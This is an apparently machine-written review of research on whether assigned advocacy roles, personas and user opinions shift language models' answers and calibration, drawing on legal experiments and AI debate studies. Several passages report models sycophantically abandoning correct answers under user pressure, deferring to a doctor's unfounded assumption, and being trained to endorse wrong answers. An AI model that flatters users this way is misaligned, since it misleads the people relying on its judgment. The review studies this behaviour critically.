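Chen, Fang and colleagues (2026) provide direct evidence on confidence from a simpler task, judging whether a document answers a search query. In *Judging with Personality and Confidence*, they prompted five models to be high or low in each of the Big Five personality traits, such as conscientiousness and neuroticism. The models graded each document from 0 to 3 and stated their confidence from 0 to 100. The researchers then compared the models' grades with those of human assessors.

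Models prompted with highly conscientious personas were confident whether they were right or wrong. Highly neurotic personas made them less confident in both cases. Personas low in conscientiousness gave the best balance between confidence when right and caution when wrong, better than using no personality prompt.

These measures penalise confidence in wrong answers and doubt about right ones, which is not quite calibration as defined here. A perfectly calibrated judge that has 70 per cent confidence in each of a hundred answers will be wrong on about thirty, and these measures would penalise its confidence in those thirty. The personas also had no preferred grade, so the study provides little evidence about the bias that an assigned side might cause.

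### The same argument from a user and side by side

Sycophancy studies have an advantage over most persona studies, because researchers can hold an argument fixed and change only who seems to be making it. In *Challenging the Evaluator*, Kim and Khashabi (2025) had eight models answer multiple-choice questions and give their reasoning. For each model, they picked questions on which another model disagreed with it, so that the first model was right on about half and the other was right on the rest.

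They then presented the other model's full argument in two ways. In one, the argument was the user's reply to the first answer, and the model had to choose a final answer. In the other, the model saw the question and both answers in a single prompt and had to pick the more accurate one. Some user replies contained only an answer, worded formally or casually. The table gives averages over the eight models.

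| How the model met the other answer | Adopted it | Gave up a right answer | Corrected a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Side by side, with full argument | 43.6% | 31.1% | 55.7% |
| User's reply, with full argument | 56.1% | 45.2% | 66.4% |
| User's reply, formal, answer only | 24.1% | 16.4% | 31.7% |
| User's reply, "Are you sure? I think the answer is C." | 53.8% | 42.5% | 64.5% |
| User's reply, "The answer should be C." | 84.5% | 75.7% | 92.9% |

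Seven of the eight models adopted the argument more often when it came from the user, while GPT-4o mini adopted it less often. The effect on accuracy was smaller than the effect on switching, because a model that switches easily also abandons wrong answers. With half the first answers right, the net gain in accuracy is half the difference between the last two columns, about 12 points side by side and 11 points after a full reply from the user.

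The most persuasive reply, "The answer should be C", contained no argument. It offers the same information as the formal reply with only an answer, but it worked more than three times as often. Kim and Khashabi attribute this to casual assertiveness. It might also be a hard case of the kind above, since a model could treat "should be" as an instruction to answer C. The user would then have fixed the conclusion, and the model would be complying without having been persuaded.

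The experiment measured switching and accuracy but did not collect probabilities, so a slight change of mind counts the same as a complete one. The two presentations also differ in more than the source of the argument. In conversation, the other answer came last, and the model's own answer appeared in its own turn. Kumaran and colleagues found that a model is more likely to keep its answer when it can see it, so the extra switching is more striking.

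### A user's belief and a third party's

Changing an answer because somebody disagrees can be sensible, since another person's opinion is often evidence. In *BASIL*, Atwell, Heydari and colleagues (2025) tried to separate such reasonable updating from sycophancy by asking models for the probability of an outcome under three conditions. The prompt gave evidence alone, the same evidence with a named third person's belief, or the same evidence with the user's belief. The shift in log odds between the last two conditions measures how much more the user's belief affects the model's answer than the third person's does.

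A second measure compares the model's answers with those implied by its own probability estimates. The researchers asked separately for the probability of the outcome before the evidence, and for the probability of the evidence if the outcome happens and if it does not. They then used Bayes' rule to calculate the answer the model should reach.

In an invented example, a model assigns an outcome a prior of 0.5 and the evidence a probability of 0.6 if the outcome happens and 0.3 if it does not, which implies a posterior of 0.67. Its estimate is 0.75 when asked directly, 0.80 when told that Olivia believes in the outcome, and 0.85 when told that the user does. Olivia's belief adds 0.29 to the log odds, and attributing the belief to the user instead adds another 0.35. The error relative to 0.67 grows from 0.08 when asked directly to 0.18 when the user holds the belief. A second model with the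 same prior and likelihoods gives 0.55 when asked directly, which is too low, and 0.65 when the user believes in the outcome. It is also sycophantic, but its error falls from 0.12 to 0.02.

With the simplest way of asking, the extra shift when the user rather than a third person held the belief was positive in all six standard models for which Atwell and colleagues reported it, ranging from 0.07 in Claude Haiku 4.5 to 1.16 in the smallest Llama model. These shifts would move a probability of 0.50 to 0.52 and 0.76, respectively. In GPT-4o mini, 0.32 of the total shift of 0.40 appeared when a third person held the belief, so a study without that condition would have overstated the model's sycophancy about fivefold.

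Error rose when models had already gone too far and usually fell when they had not gone far enough. The rise is less informative than it looks, because it covers cases in which an answer that was already too high went higher, which must increase the error. The target of 0.67 also does not account for the opinion itself. If Olivia tends to be right, moving above 0.67 may be reasonable, but it still counts as a mistake under the second measure. A model whose answers agree with its own priors may also be poorly calibrated, since the priors may be wrong.

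### Requests that assume a claim

*Pander Score* (Botas, de Font-Reaulx and Hewitt, 2026) comes closest to the border between sycophancy and advocacy. Its prompts cover 349 propositions, with the user sounding anything from sceptical to convinced. Judge models estimate how much belief the user's prompt and the tested model's reply each express. The score is the slope of the reply's belief on the prompt's, in log odds, multiplied by 100. Suppose a user sounds 20 per cent sure of a claim in one prompt and 80 per cent sure in another. A model with a score of 28 might sound 40 per cent sure in the first reply and 60 per cent sure in the second, while a model with a score of 70 might sound 27 and 73 per cent sure.

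Z.ai's GLM-5.2, the most deferential flagship model, received those scores in conversation and on tasks the user assigned. Claude Fable 5 scored 1 in conversation and 19 on tasks. All 18 models deferred more on tasks than in conversation.

In one of the researchers' example tasks, a doctor writes that a patient's symptoms clearly indicate no serious risk and asks for a report arguing for discharge. The request resembles an advocacy role because the conclusion is fixed, but the doctor also seems to believe the conclusion and will act on it. The researchers want the model to question the doctor's assumption. By contrast, they see nothing wrong with simply complying when a user preparing for a debate wants talking points for school uniforms. They therefore restricted the task score to prompts where an accurate view seemed to matter.

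The higher scores on tasks show that models leave an assumption unchallenged when they have a job to do, but not that they came to believe it. The judge models infer belief from the finished text, and a text that fulfills the task will read as if its writer believes the assumption. To learn how writing the discharge report affected the model's own estimate, researchers would have to ask it separately about the patient's actual risk.

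### Training a model to agree

Despite its title, *Calibration Collapse Under Sycophancy Fine-Tuning* (Sahoo, 2026) shows no clear loss of calibration in a model trained to agree with wrong answers. Sahoo rewarded a small model, Qwen3-8B, for endorsing wrong answers planted in the prompt, with a bonus for sounding certain. On 1,000 ordinary exam questions, the model's expected calibration error rose from 0.097 before the training to 0.103 after it, a difference that could easily be chance (p = 0.38). A copy trained on correct answers had an error of 0.099.

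The result doesn't show that sycophancy is harmless to calibration. The margins of error are wide enough to allow a rise several times as large, and the training was short. Before training, the model corrected the planted answer in two of three sampled prompts, so the training may have had less effect. Sahoo also measured confidence by the probabilities of the answer letters, which can differ from the probability a model states in words.

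### From these studies to advocacy roles

The case for expecting harm from advocacy roles on the strength of this research needs four premises:

1. An identity or a user's opinion in the prompt can shift a model's answers.
2. An instruction to argue a side pushes a model's judgment at least as hard.
3. The push is still there when the model gives its verdict.
4. A verdict that has been pushed comes with a less accurate probability.

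Users' identities and opinions almost certainly shift models' answers, but how much depends heavily on the model and the cue. Fu, Meng and colleagues (2026), in *How Identity and Opinion Shape Political Sycophancy in LLMs*, scored replies to political news from −10 (left) to +10 (right). Kimi K2.5 leaned 15.8 points further right for users described as right-wing than for those described as left-wing. But when users stated an opinion without an identity, its replies moved 5.2 points away from their view. Llama 3.3 70B responded less to identity (4.6 points) and strongly to opinion (10.3 points). If two forms of sycophancy can differ this much within one model, neither can safely be used to predict how the model responds to an advocacy role.

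It is doubtful that an instruction to argue a side affects a model's judgment as much as a user's opinion does. The instruction certainly affects the text more, since it requires a one-sided argument. But a model can go wrong by giving too much weight to a user's opinion because that opinion might be evidence, whereas a side assigned by coin toss is not evidence, and the model can be told this in the prompt. A model's tendency to please users could even help, because a user who ends the role and asks for an accurate probability would presumably be pleased to get one.

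The model may take the assignment as a sign of what the user thinks, since somebody who asks for the best case that a drug is unsafe may well believe that it is. A role gap could then be the result of sycophancy. Researchers could test this by varying the assigned side and the user's stated opinion independently. If the verdict follows the opinion whichever side the model has argued, the role is not the cause of the gap.

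In a similar study, Fu and colleagues gave five models a left-wing, centrist or right-wing persona and also varied what the models knew about the user. The persona accounted for 11 to 25 per cent of the variation in the replies' political position, but at most 1.3 per cent of the variation in how far the user moved them. The two influences were largely additive, so researchers could probably use the same design to separate the effect of an assigned role from that of a user's opinion.

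The inference from persona and sycophancy studies to assigned advocacy fails most clearly on whether the effect lasts after its cause is removed. In the persona studies, the model was still in character when it answered, and in the sycophancy studies, the user's opinion was still under discussion. Nobody withdrew the persona or the opinion and then asked again. The persona results are therefore a reason to be wary of systems that ask an advocate for a probability without first ending its role, because its answer may be part of the performance. They provide little evidence about an advocate that has been released from its role, and none about a fresh copy that never had it.

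Shifting a forecast in one direction can make it better or worse, as the overcautious model in the invented case shows. Personality prompts sometimes improved the match between confidence and correctness, and sycophantic training hardly changed it. For advocacy roles, researchers don't need the analogy with personas and sycophancy, because they can assign both sides of the same claim, and the role gap then sets a minimum for the harm to the Brier score. The same would hold for a liberal and a conservative juror who each stated a probability that the defendant held the knife. Wu's jurors chose charges instead, so their answers have no Brier score.

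## Adversarial and inquisitorial procedure in experiments

The opposing parties choose the evidence that a judge hears in an adversarial trial, while the court chooses it in an inquisitorial one. Since the 1970s, researchers have compared the two procedures in a small number of laboratory experiments. Some tested whether the procedure can restrain a judge who already leans one way, and others tracked what happened to a body of evidence before it reached the judge.

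### Judges who expect guilt

The legal philosopher Lon Fuller believed that hearing two opposed advocates protects judges from the tendency "to judge too swiftly in terms of the familiar". Thibaut, Walker and Lind tested this in *Adversary Presentation and Bias in Legal Decision Making* (1972). College students acted as judges in the case of a man who had used force against an attacker in a tavern, and decided whether self-defence justified it. They heard 50 short statements of fact, half suggesting that the force was lawful and half that it was not.

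In the adversarial version, one presenter sat at a table marked "prosecution" and read the damaging statements, and another sat at a table marked "defense" and read the favourable ones. In the inquisitorial version, a single presenter read all 50 statements, still sorted into the same two groups. Half of the judges had first heard a series of other cases in which this kind of action was usually unlawful, so they came to the trial expecting guilt.

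Judges who did not expect guilt reached similar verdicts in both versions, but those who expected it convicted more often when a single presenter read everything. The difference was largest halfway through, among judges who had so far heard only the damaging statements.

Diamond and Zeisel, who reviewed this research in 1977, suggested that judges discount what a partisan tells them but trust a lone presenter to be balanced. That could explain the result if judges who expect guilt tend to give incriminating statements too much weight, because discounting would reduce this error even though it would not remove the expectation.

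Criticism followed quickly, including *Legal decisionmaking and bias* (1973) in the University of Colorado Law Review. Damaska argued in *Presentation of Evidence and Factfinding Precision* (1975) that the experiment had not compared the two procedures. In an inquisitorial trial the judge questions the witnesses, but the experiment's judges only listened in both versions. They also had no evidence to test, because they received every statement as an established fact. To Damaska this looked more like closing arguments than the presentation of evidence.

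A judge who asks the questions might be more prone to bias than the students were. European judges usually read the case file before the trial, and Damaska accepts that they form early theories, ask questions that suit those theories and are more receptive to answers that fit. A passive judge can suspend judgment for longer, but an active judge can ask a question that overturns the theory without relying on someone else to ask it.

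Damaska also objected that nobody knew the right verdict, so the judges who followed their expectation may have been correct. The evenly balanced file made the expectation unusually powerful. He compared the judges to Buridan's donkey, which needs a push to choose between two equal haystacks. An instruction to acquit if there was reasonable doubt might have removed the difference between the versions.

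The objection is even more serious for a judge who states probabilities. If the earlier cases were typical, they supplied a base rate. If 70 per cent of such actions are unlawful and the 25 statements on each side cancel out exactly, the right probability of guilt is still 0.70. A judge who ends at 0.50 has resisted the "bias" but has an expected Brier score 0.04 worse. Weakening a judge's prior leaning improves the verdict only when the leaning is unfounded, and the experiment could not distinguish a prejudice from a sound expectation.

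### Buying facts for a client or for the court

Lind, Thibaut and Walker next studied the lawyers. In *Discovery and Presentation of Evidence in Adversary and Nonadversary Proceedings* (1973), they had 104 first-year law students investigate a similar case. Two friends, Adams and Zemp, had gambled heavily together and met in a tavern. Zemp knocked Adams down and threw something at him, and Adams stabbed him in the stomach with a piece of glass. The only issue was whether Adams had used too much force.

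The students bought facts from the experimenter in five rounds and then chose which ones to pass on to the judge. Each additional fact cost more than the last, and students believed that the points they had left would affect their pay. Half of them worked for a client and earned more if the client won. The others worked for the court and were told to help the judge reach "as fair and accurate a decision as possible". Every student knew whether the opposing lawyer worked for a client or for the court.

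The researchers arranged for 25, 50 or 75 per cent of the facts a student bought to be favourable. They measured one-sidedness with an index that is 0 if a lawyer passes on the same mix of facts he found and 1 if he passes on only favourable ones. The table gives three figures per cell, for files that were 25, 50 and 75 per cent favourable.

| Lawyer works for | Opponent works for | Facts bought | Bias index |
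|---|---|---|---|
| Client | Client | 27.5, 19.6, 17.0 | 0.81, 0.88, 0.86 |
| Client | Court | 24.5, 22.4, 19.5 | 0.95, 0.97, 0.94 |
| Court | Client | 21.5, 23.6, 22.5 | 0.01, 0.06, 0.15 |
| Court | Court | 19.0, 21.6, 23.5 | 0.02, 0.01, 0.01 |

An index of 0.81 for a file that is 25 per cent favourable means that about 86 per cent of the facts the lawyer passed on were favourable (0.25 + 0.81 × 0.75). In the other conditions, the share for clients' lawyers was 94 to 99 per cent. The court's lawyers passed on nearly the mix they had found.

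This experiment only partly supported the argument, often made by defenders of adversarial trials, that partisans search harder and so bring more facts to light. Clients' lawyers bought significantly more facts than the court's lawyers did when 25 per cent of the facts favoured their side, but there was no significant difference when the facts were balanced or favourable. Pairs of lawyers presented between 18 and 20 different facts on average, whoever they worked for, so the judge did not receive more information from clients' lawyers.

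Lawyers working for a client were less one-sided when the opposing lawyer also worked for a client. Lind and colleagues suspected that fierce competition led the students playing the lawyers to misread some unfavourable facts as helpful. In support, they found that students who overestimated the share of favourable facts tended to pass on more unfavourable ones. Diamond and Zeisel offered a simpler explanation. A lawyer who expects an opponent to reveal a damaging fact may prefer to mention it first, as defence lawyers do when they ask their own client about a criminal record. If they are right, expecting an opponent makes an advocate somewhat more candid even before the opponent has spoken.

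### A lopsided file after both sides have selected

To find out what would reach a judge, Lind and colleagues paired the students and pooled the facts each pair had chosen to present. In the table, the first number of each split is the share that favours the weaker side or, if only one lawyer has a client, the share that favours that lawyer.

| The two lawyers work for | Facts found | Facts presented |
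|---|---|---|
| The court, both | 50–50 | 50–50 |
| The court, both | 25–75 | 25–75 |
| A client and the court | 50–50 | 60–40 |
| A client and the court | 25–75 | 33–67 |
| A client and the court | 75–25 | 88–12 |
| Opposing clients | 50–50 | 50–50 |
| Opposing clients | 25–75 | 36–64 |

When both lawyers had clients, a balanced file stayed balanced, but a lopsided one became less lopsided. The difference in how many facts the lawyers bought explains almost all of this change. The lawyer with the weaker case bought 27.5 facts, a quarter of them favourable (6.9), while the opponent bought 17.0, three quarters of them favourable (12.75). If each passed on only the favourable facts, the judge would receive 19.6, with 35 per cent of them supporting the weaker side, close to the observed 36 per cent.

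If both lawyers had bought 22 facts, the weaker side would have had 5.5 to present and the stronger side 16.5, so the weaker side's share would still have been 25 per cent. Two equally diligent partisans therefore preserve the proportions of the file when they select facts, and the distortion arose because the lawyers searched unequally.

Some damaging facts probably never reached the judge. The weaker side's lawyer had bought about 21 facts unfavourable to their own client, but the opponent had found only about 13 such facts. At least eight could therefore have reached the judge only through that lawyer.

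How much this matters depends on how the judge uses the facts. Suppose that each fact has a likelihood ratio of 1.5, like the items in the ten-item file, that the facts are independent, and that the judge starts at 0.50 and takes every fact at face value. Two lawyers for the court would present about 20 facts, a quarter of them for the weaker side, and the judge would give that side a probability of 0.02. Two opposing clients' lawyers would present about 18 facts, 36 per cent of them for the weaker side, and the judge would give it 0.11. If 0.02 is right, an estimate of 0.11 adds about 0.009 to the expected Brier score.

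A single partisan facing a neutral lawyer does far more damage. Given a balanced file, such a pair presented about 20 facts, split 60–40 in the client's favor. The same judge would then give the client's side a probability of 0.84 instead of 0.50, which adds about 0.11 to the score. Twenty facts about one tavern fight are hardly independent, so both shifts are exaggerated, but the comparison between them should still hold. The neutral lawyer doesn't offset the partisan as an opponent would, because he presents facts on both sides while the partisan adds only to one.

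Lind and colleagues saw some merit in the way adversarial pairs helped the underdog. They argued that the facts lawyers happen to find may not represent all the facts, and that a shift toward the middle compensates for this "sampling error". They conceded that the shift is a disadvantage when the facts found are representative. Their argument has some numerical support, since the shift was 11 points and a random sample of 20 facts that is 25 per cent favourable has a standard error of about 10 points.

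However, when the underdog's lawyer bought more facts, he found that the same 25 per cent favoured his client, and he withheld most of the rest. A neutral reader who saw everything both lawyers bought would still have seen a 25–75 split. The compensation would also be the same size whether the lopsided split arose by chance or accurately reflected the case. A judge could produce the same effect more openly by moving the final probability toward 0.50.

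Diamond and Zeisel also question whether the extra effort would carry over to practice. Each student had only one case, whereas a busy public defender has many and may seek a plea bargain in a weak case and spend the time on another client. The judge would then receive fewer facts about the underdog's case than the file could have supplied.

Economic theory also predicts an advantage for the underdog, but for a different reason. *Adversarial Decision Making* models two parties who have the same evidence and compete by offering interpretations of it. A more extreme interpretation is less likely to win but gains the party more if it does. The court's decisions favour the party with the less likely and more extreme interpretation, but this bias disappears as the court gets better at judging how likely each interpretation is. A more capable judge would therefore help, but would not recover facts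 that neither lawyer presented.

Kobayashi and Froeb (2000), in *Evidence Production in Adversarial vs. Inquisitorial Regimes*, concluded that neither procedure is always better. In their model, the adversarial court relies on the most favourable piece of evidence from each side, while the inquisitorial court averages a sample. Which method is more accurate depends on how the evidence is distributed. For example, the centre of a distribution can be estimated from ten measurements by using either their average or the midpoint between the highest and the lowest. If values are spread evenly between fixed limits, the midpoint has less than half the mean squared error of the average, but if they follow a bell curve, it has almost twice as much. If the distribution has a long tail on one side, the midpoint is pulled toward the tail.

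A judge who knew how hard each lawyer had searched could correct much of the distortion by treating a 36–64 presentation as a 25–75 file. People seem to be poor at such corrections. *Is No News (Perceived as) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2015) reports experiments in which senders could disclose or withhold information about quality. Receivers were not suspicious enough of silence, so senders gained by withholding information. When receivers learned after each round what had been withheld, behaviour slowly moved toward full disclosure. Real judges rarely get such feedback about the facts that both sides left out.

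### When one party knows the decisive fact

In the tavern case both lawyers could buy the facts, whereas Block, Parker, Vyborna and Dusek (2000) studied disputes in which one party knew something that would discredit its own claim. A referee had to choose between "Mr. Right", who deserved to win, and "Mr. Wrong", who deserved to lose. In the adversarial version, the two parties controlled the questioning and the referee stayed silent until the decision. In the inquisitorial version, the referee controlled the inquiry and the parties were only witnesses.

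The better procedure depended on what Mr. Right knew. When only Mr. Wrong knew anything about the discrediting fact, the inquisitorial procedure uncovered it more often and led to more accurate decisions. When Mr. Right had a clue about its content, the adversarial procedure did better on both counts. This experiment had a correct outcome, unlike the two that used the tavern case, so it could measure accuracy as well as the influence of the procedure.

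*Some Experimental Evidence on Decision Making* (Block and Parker, 2000) used these data to examine disputes in which the decisive fact never came out. In the published 2004 version, inquisitorial referees were more accurate in such cases. This contradicted Shin's theory that the adversarial procedure does better when one party is better informed. Adversarial referees more often divided the disputed stake equally, while inquisitorial referees more often awarded most of it to one party.

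A procedure that leads to bolder and slightly more accurate decisions can still produce worse probabilities. Suppose a referee's division of the stake reflected how likely each party was to be in the right. A referee who always split it evenly would have a Brier score of 0.25, where lower is better. One who always awarded everything to one party would score 1 minus the share of correct decisions, and so would need to be right more than 75 per cent of the time to do better. Referees may also divide a stake in a way that seems fair to both parties, so these referees' awards are a poor measure of calibration.

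### Investigators for one side or for both

Both procedures rely on investigators to interpret the evidence before the trial. *The Legal System's Structure and Objectivity* (O'Sullivan, 2008) describes a study of these investigators by Simon, Stenstrom and Read. They had 300 people of varied ages and backgrounds investigate an accusation of academic dishonesty against a university student. Each participant worked for the prosecution, for the defence, or for the judge and both parties together. All received evidence for and against the accusation and were told to be fair and unbiased.

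Investigators for the prosecution were considerably more likely to believe the student was guilty than investigators for the defence, with the neutral group in between. Engel and Glöckner found a similar pattern among mock-trial interns, but this experiment also included people who had no side. The neutral group's middle position suggests that each partisan role shifted beliefs toward its own side. The neutral investigators were not necessarily right, since they could have misread the evidence for reasons unrelated to their role.

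The partisan investigators also distrusted their counterparts and expected to be distrusted in return. In *The Adversarial Mindset*, Simon, Ahn and colleagues (2020) later reported two experiments on this tendency, which they call "otherside bias". People in adversarial roles assumed that their opponents had similar distortions in the opposite direction. The role alone can lead an advocate to complain that the other side is misleading the court, so such a complaint is weak evidence.

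An inquisitorial system needs neutral investigators, and Simon doubts that American police can be neutral, because officers who are told to be objective also feel pressure to prosecute and close cases. Diamond and Zeisel argue that laboratory experiments compare purer procedures than any country uses. Prosecution and defence also oppose each other in European courts, and lawyers in both Europe and America suggest most of the evidence. The main difference is that European judges ask most of the questions. The difference between real courts may therefore be small even when the difference between two extreme procedures in a laboratory is large.

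### From law students to language models

The arithmetic of selection is the same for AI advocates as for human ones. If two AI advocates search the same documents and each presents only what helps its side, the judge sees a fair sample as long as both search equally far. A developer can give models equal search budgets, which no court can do with lawyers. Equal length limits would not have this effect, because they can make a lopsided file look balanced, as in the ten-item example.

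The results for one partisan and one neutral lawyer are also relevant to AI systems that combine an advocate with an impartial assistant, such as a fact-checker. Even if the assistant reports both sides faithfully, the judge will still receive too much evidence for the advocate's answer. Removing duplicate evidence would not solve this, because the advocate also finds favourable facts that the assistant missed.

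The experiments by Block and his co-authors suggest that what each AI advocate knows may matter. Two copies of a model with the same documents resemble the case where Mr. Right has a clue, since each can anticipate what the other might leave out. If only one of them has access to a database or to the results of an experiment, the case is closer to purely private information. In that case, a judge model that can question the advocates or inspect the source directly may do better than one that only listens.

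The law students' motives are much harder to carry over to AI models. The students paid for each fact and expected to earn more if their client won, and the weaker side searched harder under these incentives. A prompted model has no such stake, and how long it searches depends on its training and instructions. A model that has learned to win debates might behave more like the students.

Language models can also be much less selective than people. In the Swiss summaries Cho and colleagues studied, the model's summary as defence attorney included favourable facts at most about 4 percentage points more often than unfavourable ones. For the law students with clients, the same gap would be around 90 points if they passed on all their favourable facts. Part of the difference is due to the tasks, since the model also had to refute counterarguments, which is hard to do without mentioning unfavourable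 facts.

The defence summaries did leave out more of the facts overall, even though OpenAI's o1 averaged 670 words when writing for the defence and 380 when writing as a judge. Another model scored o1's omissions from 0 to 10 against a legal blog's summary of the same case. The judge role averaged 6.5, the prosecutor 6.6 and the three partisan attorney roles about 7.0. Most of the measured omission therefore occurred even when o1 was instructed to be impartial.

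A model may also bring its own leaning to every role. *Hiding in Plain Sight* reports an experiment in which a widely used ChatGPT model wrote more than 140,000 legal memos based on real police reports of common low-level offences. The model systematically recommended prosecution, even when the prompt took the defence's perspective. If copies of this model argued both sides of a trial, the trial might look balanced while the defence argued weakly. If another copy served as the judge, it would resemble the students who expected guilt in 1972, and the same comparison of one presenter with two could show whether opposed advocates weaken its leaning. Researchers would first have to establish how often prosecution was the right recommendation, or they would repeat the mistake of treating every expectation as a bias.

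The legal experiments mostly measured verdicts, beliefs and the selection of facts, so they provide little evidence about calibration. In 1975, Damaska proposed a better test, in which researchers would film a staged crime and list everything a careful viewer could observe. Witnesses would watch the film, and judges who had not seen it would either question the witnesses directly or listen to two lawyers question them. Each judge would then submit a list of findings, which the researchers could check against the film.

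Asking the judge for a probability with every finding would turn this experiment into a test of calibration. It would be cheap to run with language models, using documents instead of the film and the same model as the judge in both procedures. The judge who listens and the judge who asks should receive about the same amount of text, and some judges should start with a base rate that is correct for the whole set of cases. If a procedure made them abandon that base rate, their Brier scores would be worse.

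## AI and human judges who hear one advocate or two

The legal experiments mostly studied verdicts that nobody could check. Researchers who test AI debate usually choose questions with known answers and ask judges how sure they are, so they can measure whether a second advocate improves calibration as well as accuracy. In most of these studies, a lone advocate has to defend the wrong answer about half the time, while a debate always includes an advocate for the right answer.

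### Debates about a story the judge has not read

*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) used the same kind of question as Michael and colleagues, about a science-fiction story that the advocates could read and the judge could not. The advocates were all language models, and each argued for either the right answer or a tempting wrong one. A program marked their quotations as verified if they matched the story. Consultants could write twice as much per round as debaters, so the judge read about as much from one consultant as from two debaters.

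| Judge | No advocate | One advocate | Two advocates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language model | 48% right | 54% | 76% |
| People | 60% | 78% | 88% |

The second advocate accounted for 22 of the 28 points the model judge gained. Human judges gained more from the first advocate, perhaps because they were better than the model at recognizing a bad argument.

Debate can only work this well if it is easier to argue for the right answer. Khan and colleagues tested this in a tournament of 20 debaters, built from four models with different methods of picking or revising arguments. Debaters were more persuasive when they argued for the correct answer, and this advantage was larger for the more skilful ones. Consultants, by contrast, improved more on wrong answers than on right ones when the researchers generated more candidate arguments and kept the most persuasive, and the judge became less accurate.

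The advantage of the correct answer depends partly on the verified quotations. The judge's accuracy fell when advocates could argue but not quote. Khan and colleagues point out that without verified quotations, an advocate could invent a version of the story in which its answer is correct.

### Cautious people and an overconfident model

In the final test, 21 people made 953 judgments on 47 questions. Their Brier scores were better with two advocates than with one, and they were underconfident in debates. Overall, 88 per cent of their debate verdicts were right. Khan and colleagues found that 65 per cent of the debate verdicts had a confidence of at least 75 per cent, and 94 per cent of those were right. The less confident verdicts must therefore have been right about 77 per cent of the time, more often than the judges expected.

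The judges in the earlier study by Michael and colleagues were overconfident at the top of the confidence scale. Part of the difference between the two studies may come from the scale, because Khan and colleagues capped judges' confidence at 95 per cent. They also selected their 21 judges from a group of 30, based on how well the judges agreed with one another and explained their answers.

In the appendix to their study, Khan and colleagues report that Brier scores varied widely from judge to judge when the consultant was wrong, but about as little as in debates when the consultant was right. In 74 per cent of the mistaken consultancy verdicts, the judge had failed to get the key evidence out of the consultant. They explain that a judge who sees no contrary evidence can't easily tell whether none exists or the consultant is hiding it. In debates, the most common cause of a mistake was that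 the debater with the right answer chose its quotations badly. A second advocate takes over the job of finding contrary evidence from the judge, who hasn't read the story.

The researchers gave the same transcripts to GPT-4-Turbo and measured its confidence by the probabilities it assigned to the two answer letters. The model was overconfident in every procedure. It was better calibrated in debates where a person had asked questions, but those questions may have revealed what the person thought. In consultancies, even its most confident verdicts were not especially accurate.

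Khan and colleagues report that in 25 per cent of cases, swapping the labels of the two answers reversed the model's verdict while its confidence stayed above 98 per cent. By the same arithmetic as for the role gap, a judge that gives an answer 0.98 under one label and 0.02 under the other has a mean Brier score at least 0.48², or 0.23, above the best attainable. Averaging the two orders would give 0.50, indicating that the judge can't tell which answer is right.

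### Claims about COVID-19

Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, reported Brier scores from before and after people heard the advocates. The 68 judges, half with mainstream beliefs about COVID-19 and half sceptical, assessed fact-checked claims, such as the claim that homemade cloth masks block aerosols less well than surgical ones. The advocates were copies of GPT-4o with access to reference sources, and the judges could question them over three rounds. Each procedure had 448 sessions.

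| Procedure | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Brier score before | Brier score after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One advocate | 61.4% | 60.0% | 0.266 | 0.335 |
| Two advocates | 63.2% | 70.1% | 0.272 | 0.231 |

People who heard one advocate ended with a Brier score well above 0.25, the score for always answering 50 per cent, and people who heard two ended slightly below it. The trusting judge in the ten-item file showed the same pattern, with a worse score after hearing one advocate and a slightly better score after hearing two.

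Hearing one advocate barely changed how often people were right, so their score must have worsened mainly because of their confidence. A judge who gave every chosen answer the same probability, equal to the share of answers that are right, would score 0.237 at 61.4 per cent accuracy and 0.240 at 60.0 per cent. The loss of accuracy therefore accounts for about 0.003 of the 0.069 by which the score worsened. For debates, the same calculation gives 0.233 before and 0.210 after, so greater accuracy accounts for a little over half of the improvement.

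Splitting the sessions by whether the consultant was right helps to explain this. The consultant was right in 49 per cent of sessions, but judges ended up agreeing with it in 73 per cent, as calculated from the published percentages. When it was right, their accuracy rose from 62 to 84 per cent, and when it was wrong, their accuracy fell from 61 to 37 per cent. These changes nearly cancelled out in the average. Judges with mainstream beliefs who started and ended with the wrong answer became 20 points more confident after hearing a consultant, compared with 10 points after a debate.

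Judges in the study by Rahman and colleagues seem to have given in too easily to a consultant who disagreed with them. When the consultant opposed a judge's first answer, the judge switched in about 60 per cent of sessions, including half of those in which the first answer had been right. The researchers nonetheless write that a consultant who disagrees with a judge often provokes resistance.

It is less certain that the benefit of debate depends on people's prior beliefs. Debate beat consultancy by 15 points among people with mainstream beliefs and by 5 points among sceptics, but the difference between these gains was not statistically significant (p = 0.13).

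Another weakness of the Brier scores is that they treat confidence ratings as probabilities, which makes the scores look worse when ratings are low. People rated their confidence from 0 to 100, and the researchers counted ratings up to 40 as low confidence. Someone who picks "true" with a rating of 30 probably means "I'm not sure", but a 30% probability of "true" would make "false" the better answer. The comparison between procedures is more reliable than the scores themselves, because people used the same scale in both.

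### A study in which two arguments made the score worse

Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, appear to have found the opposite. They gave 192 people four two-choice questions each, on contract law, evidence law, medicine and the grammar of the artificial language Lojban. For each person, a language model's own answer was right on three of the four questions, and the researchers told participants that the model was usually but not always right. Participants stated a probability, chatted freely with the model and then stated a new probability. Half of them read one model-written argument for each answer before the chat.

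| | Rahman and colleagues | Recchia and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Without opposed arguments, people heard | an advocate that was right half the time | a model whose own answer was right 75% of the time |
| With opposed arguments, people heard | a three-round debate | two written arguments, then the same model |
| Brier score without opposed arguments | 0.335 | 0.329 |
| Brier score with opposed arguments | 0.231 | 0.376 |

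The difference of 0.046 that Recchia and colleagues found has a confidence interval from 0.013 to 0.080. But the people who read both arguments were no less accurate. They were right 73 per cent of the time, compared with 69 per cent in the other group, and they did better on the questions that the model had got wrong. Other, exploratory measures of calibration showed no difference. The Brier score combines calibration and discrimination, so the result does not establish that the arguments made people worse calibrated.

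The scores in the two columns are probably not on the same scale either. If the people who read both arguments had been completely certain of every wrong answer, those answers, 27 per cent of the total, would have added 0.27 to their score. To reach 0.376, they would also have needed an average confidence of only about 62 per cent in their right answers. People are rarely that much more confident when they are wrong, so it is more likely that Recchia and colleagues used Brier's original formula, which adds the squared errors for both answers and so doubles the score on a two-choice question. On the usual scale, the scores would then be 0.19 with the arguments and 0.16 without. Someone who always assigned a 75 per cent probability to the model's own answer would also have scored 0.19.

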